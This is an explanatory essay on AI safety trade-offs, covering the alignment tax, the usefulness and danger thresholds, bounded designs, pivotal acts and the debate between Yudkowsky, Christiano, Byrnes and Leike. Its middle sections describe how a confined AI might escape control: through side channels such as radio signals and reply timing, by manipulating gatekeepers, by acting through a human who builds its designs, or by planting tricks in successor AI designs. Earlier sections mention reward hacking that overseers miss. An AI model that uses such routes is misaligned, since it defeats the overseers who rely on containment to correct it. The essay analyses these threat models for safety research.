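# Is AI Safety Bought All at Once or by Degrees? The Either-Or View, the Alignment Tax and the Range Between

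## What the dispute is about

Engineers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer by limiting what it knows, which tools it can use, how far ahead it plans, or what it may do without permission. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether a system limited enough to be safe can still do anything that matters.

Suppose an AI research assistant in a biology laboratory can read papers, design experiments, order materials and run analyses, but stops before every step until a scientist approves. When the scientist goes home, the assistant does nothing until morning. Occasionally it proposes an experiment for reasons that nobody in the laboratory can follow. If the scientist approves it anyway, the approval step no longer offers protection, and if the scientist refuses, the laboratory loses whatever the experiment would have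 found. The dispute is about whether such an assistant is too limited to matter, or only somewhat slower than an unrestricted one and therefore just more expensive to run.

Programmers have tried a small version of this arrangement. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked its user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default safe but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026 the company switched most individual and team subscribers to a setting in which an automated check reviews each action instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use the automatic setting complete about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes offered for merging). The company was explaining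 its own decision, however, and customers who chose to switch may differ from those who did not. The figure also compares two kinds of supervision, so it does not measure the effect of having none. Taken at face value, it suggests that step-by-step approval slows programmers down without making the tool worthless to them.

The approvals also provided less safety than one might expect. Users approved 97% of the requests. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one plainly dangerous command, planted as a test, they stopped it 13.6% of the time. A limit can be very burdensome and protect very little, so the burden alone does not show whether the limit was worth having.

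Developers can also build the approval into training, before anyone uses the system. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, favours any sequence of actions that ends in a high reward, including sequences that cheat in ways people fail to notice. MONA instead scores each action immediately, adding the action's immediate reward to an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. Later outcomes don't affect the score, so training gives the system no incentive to set up a trick that would succeed only several steps later. The result is an *approval-bounded agent*, which is trained on an overseer's judgement of each step and not on the eventual outcome of its actions.

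Such an agent will also miss good moves whose value the overseer cannot see. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. No human overseer could have predicted how strong it was. Farquhar and colleagues therefore place their method on a *frontier*, a curve of the best available combinations of two good things, where more of one means less of the other. Here, developers give up some chance of novel brilliance in exchange for stronger evidence that the system's actions will turn out well. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems this way because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

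### Two thresholds on one line

The laboratory assistant is a *bounded design*: an AI system that its makers limit in what it can do, know, plan for or affect, so that it stays safe. A speed limiter restricts a delivery van in a similar way. If the fleet manager can set the limiter anywhere between 30 and 130 kilometres an hour, the van also has a *dial*, an adjustable setting that makes a system safer but less capable when turned one way, and does the reverse when turned the other. AI developers have many dials. For example, they can test for longer before release, send more of the system's actions to a human reviewer, or reduce its access to money and the internet. The laboratory could turn its dial partway by letting the assistant read and analyse freely and requiring approval only for orders and experiments.

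The *alignment tax*, which some writers call the safety tax, is the extra computing power, money or time that a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one, or the performance it loses. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compares surgery on people with equally complex surgery on large plants, where killing a tenth of the plants would be acceptable. Operating on a person would probably take at least 50% longer, and that extra time corresponds to the tax.

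Two more terms describe levels of capability. The *usefulness threshold* is the lowest capability at which an AI system does the job somebody wants it for. The *danger threshold* is the capability at which it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. Systems above the usefulness threshold and below the danger threshold make up the *middle region*. This region is like the range of painkiller doses that doctors prescribe, which are large enough to relieve a headache but too small to damage the liver.

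Both thresholds lie on a single scale of capability. If the usefulness threshold comes first, the scale has three ranges: systems too weak for the job, systems that can do the job but cannot cause a catastrophe, and systems that can do both. A developer who stops in the middle range gets the benefit without the danger of catastrophe.

Suppose instead that the danger mark comes first. The systems on the far left are again harmless and too weak to do the job. Those in the next stretch could already cause a catastrophe but still cannot do the job. Systems past the usefulness mark can do it, but they are also well past the danger mark. No system on this line is both safe and useful. Some cancer drugs have the same problem, because the dose that would clear the tumour is more than the patient can survive.

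The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, drew a picture of this sort for one job, using AI to help make AI safe. Carlsmith's "sweet spot", which other authors call a "Goldilocks zone", is a zone in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically, if people can get that work out of them, but have no workable way to disempower humanity. Carlsmith leaves open whether the zone exists, and calls the belief that it does not the "no sweet spot view". In the essay's diagram of that view, the two marks sit at the same place, and Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the danger mark might even come earlier.

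Better safeguards move the danger threshold to the right, so that a system must be more capable before it can cause a disaster. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could themselves help build those safeguards. A system past the threshold won't necessarily cause a disaster, but it has the means to, and people then depend on its choosing not to.

A single scale of capability is crude, because a system may be superb at mathematics and poor at deceiving people. One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay called the one-dimensional treatment an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The same reader had more trouble with the idea of a most capable system that a developer can safely run, because that limit could be much higher for a company that does everything right than for a real company with ordinary problems of internal coordination.

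### Useful for what, and how safe

Where the usefulness mark belongs depends on the job the AI is meant to do. Three possible jobs are serving as a product that sells, helping with safety research, and performing what writers on AI risk call a *pivotal act*, an action that would end or greatly reduce the danger from other, unsafe AI systems.

If an AI assistant that must wait for approval takes days to finish what a rival's unrestricted assistant finishes in a morning, customers may leave, even if its work is good. Research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, is under less competitive pressure. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that progress on alignment need not be a competition, since everyone gains from it, and that a loss of performance therefore matters less for an AI system doing this research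 than for one on the market. Delay still matters, however, because Leike warns that people would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment research fell behind the growth of AI capabilities. A system too weak to sell can therefore be good enough for safety research, provided its work doesn't come too late to help.

A pivotal act requires far more capability. The usual examples are feats of superhuman engineering, and an assistant that is useful in a biology laboratory may be far from able to perform them. Even within safety work, the capability required depends on the task. Carlsmith suggests that helping rival parties coordinate might require less capable AI than alignment research does. When one writer calls a bounded system useless and another calls it very useful, they may be thinking of different tasks.

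The word "safe" is similarly incomplete without a tolerated level of risk. Yudkowsky's statements show how much risk some people would accept. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for justified belief that a "pivotally useful" artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities like a human's or beyond) will not kill literally everyone, and considers even that too difficult. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as willing to accept a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people if the system carried out a pivotal task. The 2017 page counts a project as careful if it keeps its chance of success above 25%. An aviation regulator would reject such odds, which make sense only to someone who expects the alternative to be worse.

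Carlsmith's test for the sweet spot is stricter than Yudkowsky's and depends on what AI systems could do, whatever their inclinations. They pass only if they have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with more than trivial probability. A system could fail this test and still pass one of Yudkowsky's if people had good reason to trust its motives. A stricter risk tolerance also moves the danger mark to the left, so a middle region that exists for someone willing to run a 40% risk may not exist for someone who will accept only 1%.

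### The alignment tax, from none to all

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. Yudkowsky described it on a page that the EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax* dates to February 2017. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one careful and one cutting every possible corner, and proposes that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Much of his case rests on comparisons with other engineering, such as the almost bug-free code NASA has produced for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also argues that if major actions have to go through a person, people become a "rate-limiting factor" and the process can't run at full speed. These are arguments by analogy from before the present generation of AI systems, and they support the claim that safety takes extra time better than they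 support the figure of 50%.

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the name to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The main diagram in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) splits the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The researcher Rohin Shah remarked in a summary posted below the piece that the tax appears only under alignment. In this fairly narrow sense, the tax covers making an AI try to do what its users want, but not making it less prone to mistakes. Discussing bounded designs requires the wider sense, in which any safety measure can carry a tax, because limiting what a system can do need not change what it is trying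 to do.

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", a developer loses no performance by aligning the system and has no reason to release an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", the developer loses all of it and must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. *What is an alignment tax*, a short explainer on the same site, says that losing everything could mean the aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power, or be completely useless. *Alignment Tax* says the truth probably lies between the extremes, and reports two responses that Christiano distinguished. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

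The belief that a safe AI must be useless closely resembles Max Tax, but it is a weaker claim. Someone who holds it can accept that a bounded system keeps most of its abilities and still think it useless, because even a small loss can leave it unable to do the job in question.

On the *either-or view*, any AI limited enough to be safe is too limited to do the job that matters. On the *price view*, safety measures require sacrificing some capability, money or time, some measures more than others, and people can accept the loss or work to reduce it. On the *middle-region view*, some systems are capable enough to do an important job but not to cause a catastrophe, at least for a time.

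## The case that a bounded AI is either unsafe or useless

Yudkowsky set out the either-or view in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that seems safe, Bob describes a way it could still do harm, and Alice adds a restriction to rule that out. They continue until Alice has a design that Bob thinks might really be safe, but by then neither can say how it would rescue the world from other, more dangerous AI systems.

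### The provability oracle

Alice begins with an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob first objects that "only answer questions" is itself a goal. If the programmers fail to instil it correctly, the AI may pursue something else. Bob also objects that an oracle can't directly protect people from other AI systems, while a *genie*, an AI that carries out instructions in the world, might. If the oracle is only 0.01% safer than the genie, Bob says, it isn't worth having. At this point Bob is still weighing safety against usefulness, and might accept a much safer oracle.

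Alice therefore puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers. Bob replies that the radio signal depends on electrons moving through the computer's circuits, so the AI might be able to shape the signal. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob points out that it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alice decides not to tell the AI that people exist, but Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. She limits each answer to a few bits, and when Bob says that the AI could pass extra information through the timing of its replies, she controls the timing too.

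Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI, since a few bits are still enough to choose between them. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with the wrong goals could pick whichever policy was more likely to produce a hostile AI later. Alice then removes the need for trust by limiting the AI to trying to prove theorems that people chose beforehand, working from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for most of mathematics. A verifier program checks each step of the proof mechanically and outputs 1 if the proof holds and 0 if it doesn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever sees the proof.

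This design is the *provability oracle*. In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe a close variant and say that it gives trustworthy knowledge that a theorem is provable, as long as the AI can't hack the verifier. The AI could still withhold a proof, so people learn much less from a 0 than from a 1.

Bob agrees that the complete system might work but says it is now useless. Alice protests that it could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, spend most of their time thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so Bob estimates that having the oracle from the start would have put their field a week or a month ahead. Alice offers to make the AI more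 helpful by letting it suggest theorems too. This worries Bob again, because an AI that proposes the outlines of future AI designs could slip a deadly trick into them.

The dialogue follows only one path of restrictions, and the same author wrote both sides. It also sets extreme standards for "safe" and "useful". Bob assumes an opponent vastly more intelligent than any person, so he treats every gap in the defences as an escape route. He also won't call anything useful unless it saves the world. Someone who expected a less capable opponent, or wanted a smaller benefit, could have stopped at one of Alice's earlier designs.

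### What "useless" means

AI systems have since done much of what Alice hoped for, with answers that a machine can check. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, a summary of work by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that uses language models to propose proof strategies. The agent then checks its proofs in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows. It solved nine previously unsolved problems of the kind that the mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing.

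A much larger result followed on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's mathematicians announced that 10,000 autonomous AI agents they directed had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". As the science magazine Quanta reported, this resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and the result has passed a formal check in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) adds that Lean plays a major role in a separate project on the same equations by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

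AI systems that produce checkable proofs are therefore very valuable to mathematics, but they are also far less restricted than the provability oracle. People can read their proofs and learn from them, whereas Alice's design throws the proof away. These systems can also find things that nobody thought to ask for. In August 2026 Anthropic described a result about the Riemann zeta function that its model Claude had reached as an unintended by-product of a more ambitious request. Two of the company's mathematicians examined how it related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee produced a version for Lean. An oracle that accepts only theorems chosen in advance would have missed the result, as Bob's remark about thinking up theorems suggests.

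Lean checks only the proof, not what else the system that wrote it is able or inclined to do, so these successes are no evidence that the systems behind them are safe.

Bob could accept all of this. The dialogue already grants that the oracle would put certain fields of mathematics decades ahead, and it uses "useless" to mean "not pivotal". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as events that don't qualify. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015, but the term spread only after 2020, and most people probably picked it up from context without reading the definition.

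The definition is deliberately narrow because researchers who want their work to sound important can nearly always connect it to the survival of humanity through some chain of effects. Mathematics helps alignment research, for instance, so any advance in mathematics might seem to count. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the red aces are superintelligences that turn out well and the black aces are superintelligences that turn out badly. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

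This discourages exaggeration, but it also means an extremely valuable system can fail the test. Forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but none would count as pivotal. So whether a bounded AI is useless in Bob's sense depends partly on whether small contributions can add up.

### Impossible, or not yet found?

*Relevant limited AI* treats finding a limited but pivotal system as an open problem and does not call such a system impossible. The problem is to find a task that an AI could perform under limits that make it much safer, and that would still be useful enough to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky and alexei name three kinds of task that would count as a solution.

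- The goal is so easy to specify that programmers are unlikely to get it wrong. This also requires a reliable way to keep the AI's side effects small.
- An AI that runs on known algorithms and doesn't improve itself can do the task. This requires a reliable way to build such an AI.
- The limits leave the AI so few options that people can contain it, yet one of those options is a trustworthy solution that nobody could have found otherwise.

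The provability oracle comes close to the last of these but lacks the solution. According to the entry, nobody has stated a plan that would save the world given a superhuman ability to detect which theorems are provable. The entry also rules out an agreement to build only provability oracles, because humanity can't coordinate on one kind of AI indefinitely. Its section on additional difficulties contains only a reminder to fill it in later, and the entry gives no argument that every candidate must fail.

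Arbital describes a limited AI that would be pivotal. Its makers prevent it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can still build molecular machinery. They use the AI to scan fifty human researchers and run them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives those researchers centuries of thinking time to solve alignment before anyone else builds a superintelligence. This AI is extremely powerful even though its makers limit what it may think about. The either-or view therefore rules out only a system that is pivotal and also safe *because it is weak*. It leaves open whether a powerful system with well-chosen limits could be both pivotal and safe.

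*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if machine-readable proofs alone could save the world, he would switch at once to research on AIs that produce them, because such an AI seems a lot easier to build. On this account, the obstacle is more the lack of a world-saving use for the proofs than the difficulty of building a safe theorem prover.

The same post suggests using a mathematical AI to earn more than $100 billion through applications in finance, materials science and other fields. The money would pay for an intelligence agency that would watch for dangerous AI research and then build support for an international ban. For comparison, the post puts the CIA's annual budget at $15 billion.

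The plan has several weaknesses. Its author admits spending much less time on how to stop the research, which is the step that matters. A commenter objected that this was really two plans, one to make money and another to save the world with it, and the author agreed that a very rich backer could fund the second without any AI. The plan also takes the mathematical AI beyond its limits, since the AI is supposed to attack widely used forms of cryptography and find unknown security flaws in software, which would make it dangerous in anyone's hands.

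### Why a weak system could not protect anyone

Yudkowsky took a harder line in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He considers a "pivotal weak use", something that an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous and that would still stop others from destroying the world. He says nobody has named one because "nothing like that exists."

The argument starts from competition. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the powerful groups all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. A developer who builds only a harmless AI has therefore not solved the problem. *AGI Ruin* compares this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous AI six months later.

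So somebody has to stop the rivals. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that builds tiny machines to burn every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. If a much easier act were enough, people could do it today without AI. He thinks they can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The AI must therefore contribute something that people could not have worked out themselves.

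That contribution also makes the AI dangerous. An AI that finds a plan nobody else could find is searching options people haven't considered, so they can't foresee all the consequences of its plan. *AGI Ruin* compares people in this position to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the full design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air comes out, because the design uses physical laws that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky argues that if people can understand every effect of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. Anyone who wants a pivotal act must run a system able to kill everybody and rely on its design to prevent that, as nuclear reactor operators rely on the reactor's design to prevent a meltdown.

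In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects the demand for one decisive act. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI convincingly enough to change policy. They could also use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none of them were pivotal. Christiano wants many such contributions, which correspond to the cards in Arbital's deck that each add a percentage point.

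Christiano also expects the useful systems to arrive first. An AI can help in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before any AI can double the pace of AI research. By the time one can do that, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. Large engineering projects also need not depend on one mind with an incomprehensible plan. Developers could train systems on small tasks with quick feedback and combine them in big collaborations, at first with many people involved. This weakens the inference that an AI must be cleverer than people to add anything, since a large amount of ordinary competent work may also achieve what people could not manage alone.

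But Christiano says these disagreements are mostly stated without argument, and he agrees with the other side that persuading everyone not to build powerful AI is a hard problem of international politics. He also grants that help from AI doesn't make the alignment problem go away, because if people can't solve it, there is little reason to assume that AI systems will. Small contributions help only if enough of them arrive in time. Bob's last worry also applies to these contributions, since an AI that helps design its successors has ample opportunity to influence them.

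On whether people can check an AI's plans, Christiano replies that in nearly every field of research and development, verifying an answer is much easier than producing one. The checked proofs of 2026 support this rule, but they don't show that it extends to the plans Yudkowsky has in mind, because they come from mathematics, where verification works best. Lean can confirm every step of a proof about fluids, but no comparable program can confirm that a set of molecular machines will do only what its designer promised once they are out in the world.

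### The sealed box

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since restated the case without relying on pivotal acts. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an old proposal to confine an advanced AI to a sealed computer and let it communicate only with trained gatekeepers. They write that developers could make an AI harmless by burying the computer in a dozen metres of concrete, and that this AI would be "safe, but useless" because it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything.

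Suppose the developers then let it talk to one person, also named Alice, in the hope of getting miraculous new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, building things that no human could have designed, so the AI can in effect act on the physical world through her.

This argument works even if Alice never opens the box, because she follows the AI's instructions willingly, and getting them was the reason for building it. Readers often mistake the argument for a claim about persuasion. Yudkowsky separately thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way out, and he once won $20 by playing the AI in a private chat and convincing a human gatekeeper to release him.

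The argument is more convincing about its two extremes than about the step between them. A buried computer has no influence on the world, and an AI that directs Alice's construction work has a lot. The provability oracle has very little, and Bob admitted that it might be safe. Whether intermediate cases are possible depends on the job. Alice can't inspect technology beyond human understanding before she builds it, but she can read and test the code for a faster sorting program. The boxed-AI argument is therefore strong for superhuman inventions and much weaker for work that a competent person could review.

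Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the debate has become quaint, because AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. A company earns more from an AI that reads customers' email than from one that can't, and if it kept its AI tightly confined, it would lose out to a more reckless competitor. This is a prediction about what companies will do, and it could be right even if confinement would work.

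### The premises and their reach

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to. This is an empirical forecast about chips, algorithms and secrecy.
2. Those developers will not all hold back for long. This is an empirical claim about politics.
3. Preventing catastrophe therefore takes a decisive act that stops them, because smaller contributions won't add up to enough in time. This is empirical too, although the strict definition of "pivotal" can make it look like a matter of logic.
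4. People can't perform such an act without an AI that finds plans they could not have found. This is an empirical claim about what people, and large numbers of modest AI systems, can do.
5. People can't check those plans well enough to make them safe. This is empirical, and the answer may differ from one kind of plan to another.
6. An AI able to devise such a plan could also devise one that kills everyone. This is partly a conceptual claim about what planning is, and partly an empirical one about which abilities come together in real systems.
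7. So an AI that can perform the act is above the danger threshold, and an AI below that threshold can't perform it. This follows from the rest.

For this one job, then, there is no middle region. The conclusion doesn't extend to jobs that require less power, and a reader who rejects any of the empirical premises doesn't have to accept it.

Alignment researchers disagree about several of these claims. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records eight team members' views on each item of Yudkowsky's list. Some of their strongest disagreement was with the need for a pivotal act. The team accepted that something must end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people must do it in a single unilateral step. They were divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building dangerous AI, whether narrow AI would be enough, and whether weak pivotal acts exist.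 Some agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts, but only if "pivotal" means a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole situation. One thought people could end the danger by cooperating, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, without any AI system having dangerous capabilities.

The answers are more useful for locating the dispute than for settling whether the premises are true, since they are eight opinions from one company. The respondents also found that they often agreed with an item as worded but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. The open questions they drew from the dispute included how powerful a system has to be to save the world, and whether AI will become useful for alignment and cooperation before it becomes capable of advanced deception.

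The argument is also only about designs within reach, though it is easy to read it more broadly. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that aligning a powerful AI is possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He doubts that anyone will find the methods in time, given that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

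His denial that weak pivotal acts exist also concerns the present situation, though it sounds more absolute. His claim is that only a very powerful system could change "the current world" enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He supports this with the reasoning about rivals and the fact that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one. Neither is an impossibility theorem, a mathematical proof that rules out every design of a given kind. A failed search is stronger evidence the more thorough it was, and the candidates could change if the world did. If governments had already agreed to stop dangerous AI projects and lacked only a reliable way to detect them, a fairly modest AI that helped inspectors find them might be enough.

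## The case that safety is a matter of degree and price

In October 2021 Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like the human brain, criticized some of his colleagues for rejecting safety proposals because they came with a dial, a setting that makes an AI safer but less capable. He argued that every proposal has such a dial, and that people should ask how much harm it does and how to reduce that harm.

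Byrnes accepts dials that trade safety against capability only because he thinks nobody can avoid them. He says they "stink", because someone will always have a reason to turn them towards capability. That person may be ambitious, have a child dying of cancer, or run a company that is about to lay off thousands of people. Insurance could in principle make developers pay for the risks they take, but it doesn't work for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

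### Four dials

He gives four examples.

- **Testing before release.** People, money and computers that a company uses to test one system are not building the next one. Some testing makes a system more capable, because the team learns how it works, so even a developer with no interest in safety would do a certain amount. Any testing beyond that amount trades capability for safety.
- **Humans in the loop.** An AI gets more done if nobody pauses it for study and if it may carry out plans that people don't understand. It is also more dangerous.
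- **Access to resources.** Money, extra computers and an unfiltered internet connection make an AI more capable. If its goals turn out to be wrong, they also make the failure faster and harder to reverse.
- **Obeying norms and laws.** Developers can make an AI more or less cautious about law and custom. The biology assistant might refuse to order any chemical whose legal status is unclear. It would then break fewer laws, but it would also hold up some perfectly good experiments.

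A sympathetic critic pointed out that a list of examples is a poor way to show that something is inevitable, since the author chooses the examples. But the critic found a better argument in the list. Every proposal has to settle questions of testing, supervision, resources and norms, and more caution would be valuable in at least one of these areas unless there were some special reason why it had no value in any of them.

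For testing, the critic could think of two such reasons. The AI might deceive people so well that no test could catch it, but then careful people would not want to release it, which would be a much greater sacrifice than testing. Or everyone might already be certain that the AI was safe, which the critic thought wildly improbable. This is a good argument but not a proof, and nobody has defined "safety" and "capability" precisely enough to give one.

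Even if safety is inevitably a matter of degree, increasing it may mean giving up very little capability. Beren Millidge, in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), objects to treating capability as a single quantity. In an old thought experiment, an AI kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer wants an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer who shortens its planning horizon gives up almost nothing. Millidge adds that some restrictions on language models made people willing to pay for them, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) looks for safety features that would add capability.

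The paperclip example is an easy case, though. Companies do want AI systems that can carry out year-long projects, and a year may be long enough for a catastrophic plan. A limit that ruled out only plans longer than any customer needs would cost developers little revenue, but it might not prevent much harm.

### When to throw a proposal away

Byrnes would still discard some proposals. He first asks whether the alignment tax is infinite, meaning that an unsafe AI could devise and carry out plans that the safe AI could not, even with extra time, money or computing power. The tax on a job is finite if the safe AI needs ten days to do what an unsafe one does in a day, and infinite if the safe AI would never finish.

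When the tax is infinite, Byrnes asks whether the safe AI's capability ceiling is too low for it to do superhuman research on AI safety. He chose this threshold because of bootstrapping, a strategy in which people use a safe AI to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. If the ceiling is too low, he says, the proposal goes "straight into the garbage". Otherwise it stays under consideration, and the lower the tax the better.

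The approval-bounded agent shows why Byrnes needs both questions. Its training may prevent it from finding a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 however long it runs, in which case the tax for such moves is infinite. Byrnes would still keep the agent if safety research can progress through steps that an overseer can recognise as valuable.

If the answer to both questions is yes, every AI that is safe under the proposal falls below the usefulness threshold. This is the either-or verdict, with safety research as the job that matters. Byrnes's framework therefore includes the either-or view as the special case in which both answers are yes for every proposal. But safety research is easier than a pivotal act, so a system could pass Byrnes's test and fail Bob's.

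Byrnes himself is pessimistic about many bounded designs. In a text last revised in January 2026, he considers AI sealed in a box, an AI mathematician that knows nothing about people, and "tool" AI with no goals of its own. He thinks engineers could build a leakproof box if they really tried, and he admires one design with airtight seals and laser interlocks. But he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that acting on the AI's answers lets it influence the world outside the box, and he calls the mathematician a "fun toy", much as Bob dismissed the provability oracle. He concludes that these options are either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building a human-level AI at all, although he supports secure boxes as one layer of protection among several. So a person can weigh safety against what it requires giving up and still find most of these designs worthless.

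He is more hopeful about limiting what an AI wants. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes sketches a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people switch it off or change its goals and doesn't try to influence the decision. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average:

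score = *w* × control + (1 − *w*) × paperclips

The weight *w* can be set anywhere from 0, where the AI cares only about paperclips, to 1, where it cares only about leaving people in control. Byrnes argues that an AI's concern with future results is "not all-or-nothing". People care about other things besides results, and they still invented rocket engines. He accepts that an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them, and that getting the sketch to work reliably might require further safety measures with drawbacks of their own.

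Under a simple average, a plan expected to produce enough paperclips can score well overall despite a terrible score on human control, unless the paperclip score has an upper limit. Byrnes allows for "something more complicated", which could include a minimum score for control, but he doesn't specify it. One commenter told him to write "the humans remain in control" as a formula in a toy environment before expecting anyone to believe that the design works. Byrnes also says it is an open question what the AI would do in strange situations where its idea of human control breaks down. The sketch makes a low alignment tax plausible, but the design does not exist yet.

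### What the tax consists of

Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, using examples from 2022.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability at some task. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, although Leike notes that the products differed in other ways.

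Leike proposes measuring this tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the extra attempts, as in the two-attempt case, gives 30%. The measure works only if more computing power can close the gap. If it can't, and neither can time or money, the tax is infinite in Byrnes's sense.

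A *development tax* is the money and effort spent aligning a model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. Leike roughly guesses that this added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. Most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between training a model and aligning it well enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022, OpenAI could do the same work in three months by reusing data and code.

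These figures are for making a chatbot helpful and inoffensive, so they are weak evidence of how large the alignment tax would be for preventing a catastrophe. Leike also warns that the methods behind the figures will eventually stop working, when models take on tasks whose results people struggle to judge.

How large an alignment tax a developer can accept depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for safety research, depending on the numbers. Suppose AI systems do the alignment work for each new model, and that without any tax this work would cost 1% as much as developing the model. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, bringing the total to only 11% of the development cost. A hundredfold tax would make the alignment work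 about as expensive as developing the model. The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, because otherwise the increases compound.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, and showed that their importance depends on the kind of contest. If the first AI to reach some level of ability improves so fast that its owner takes control of the future, the outcome depends almost entirely on the date. A project loses if its system arrives 100 days late, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy over decades, the date hardly matters, but cost and performance do.

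One of Kokotajlo's examples is a bounded design, an AI that deliberately avoids having a large effect on the world. He suspects that it would compete well enough in the gradual economy but do very badly as an adviser to a world leader in a struggle between great powers, because advisers need to have an effect. He calls these judgements "hot takes". If they are roughly right, a limit that barely reduces an AI's competitiveness in one setting can severely reduce it in another.

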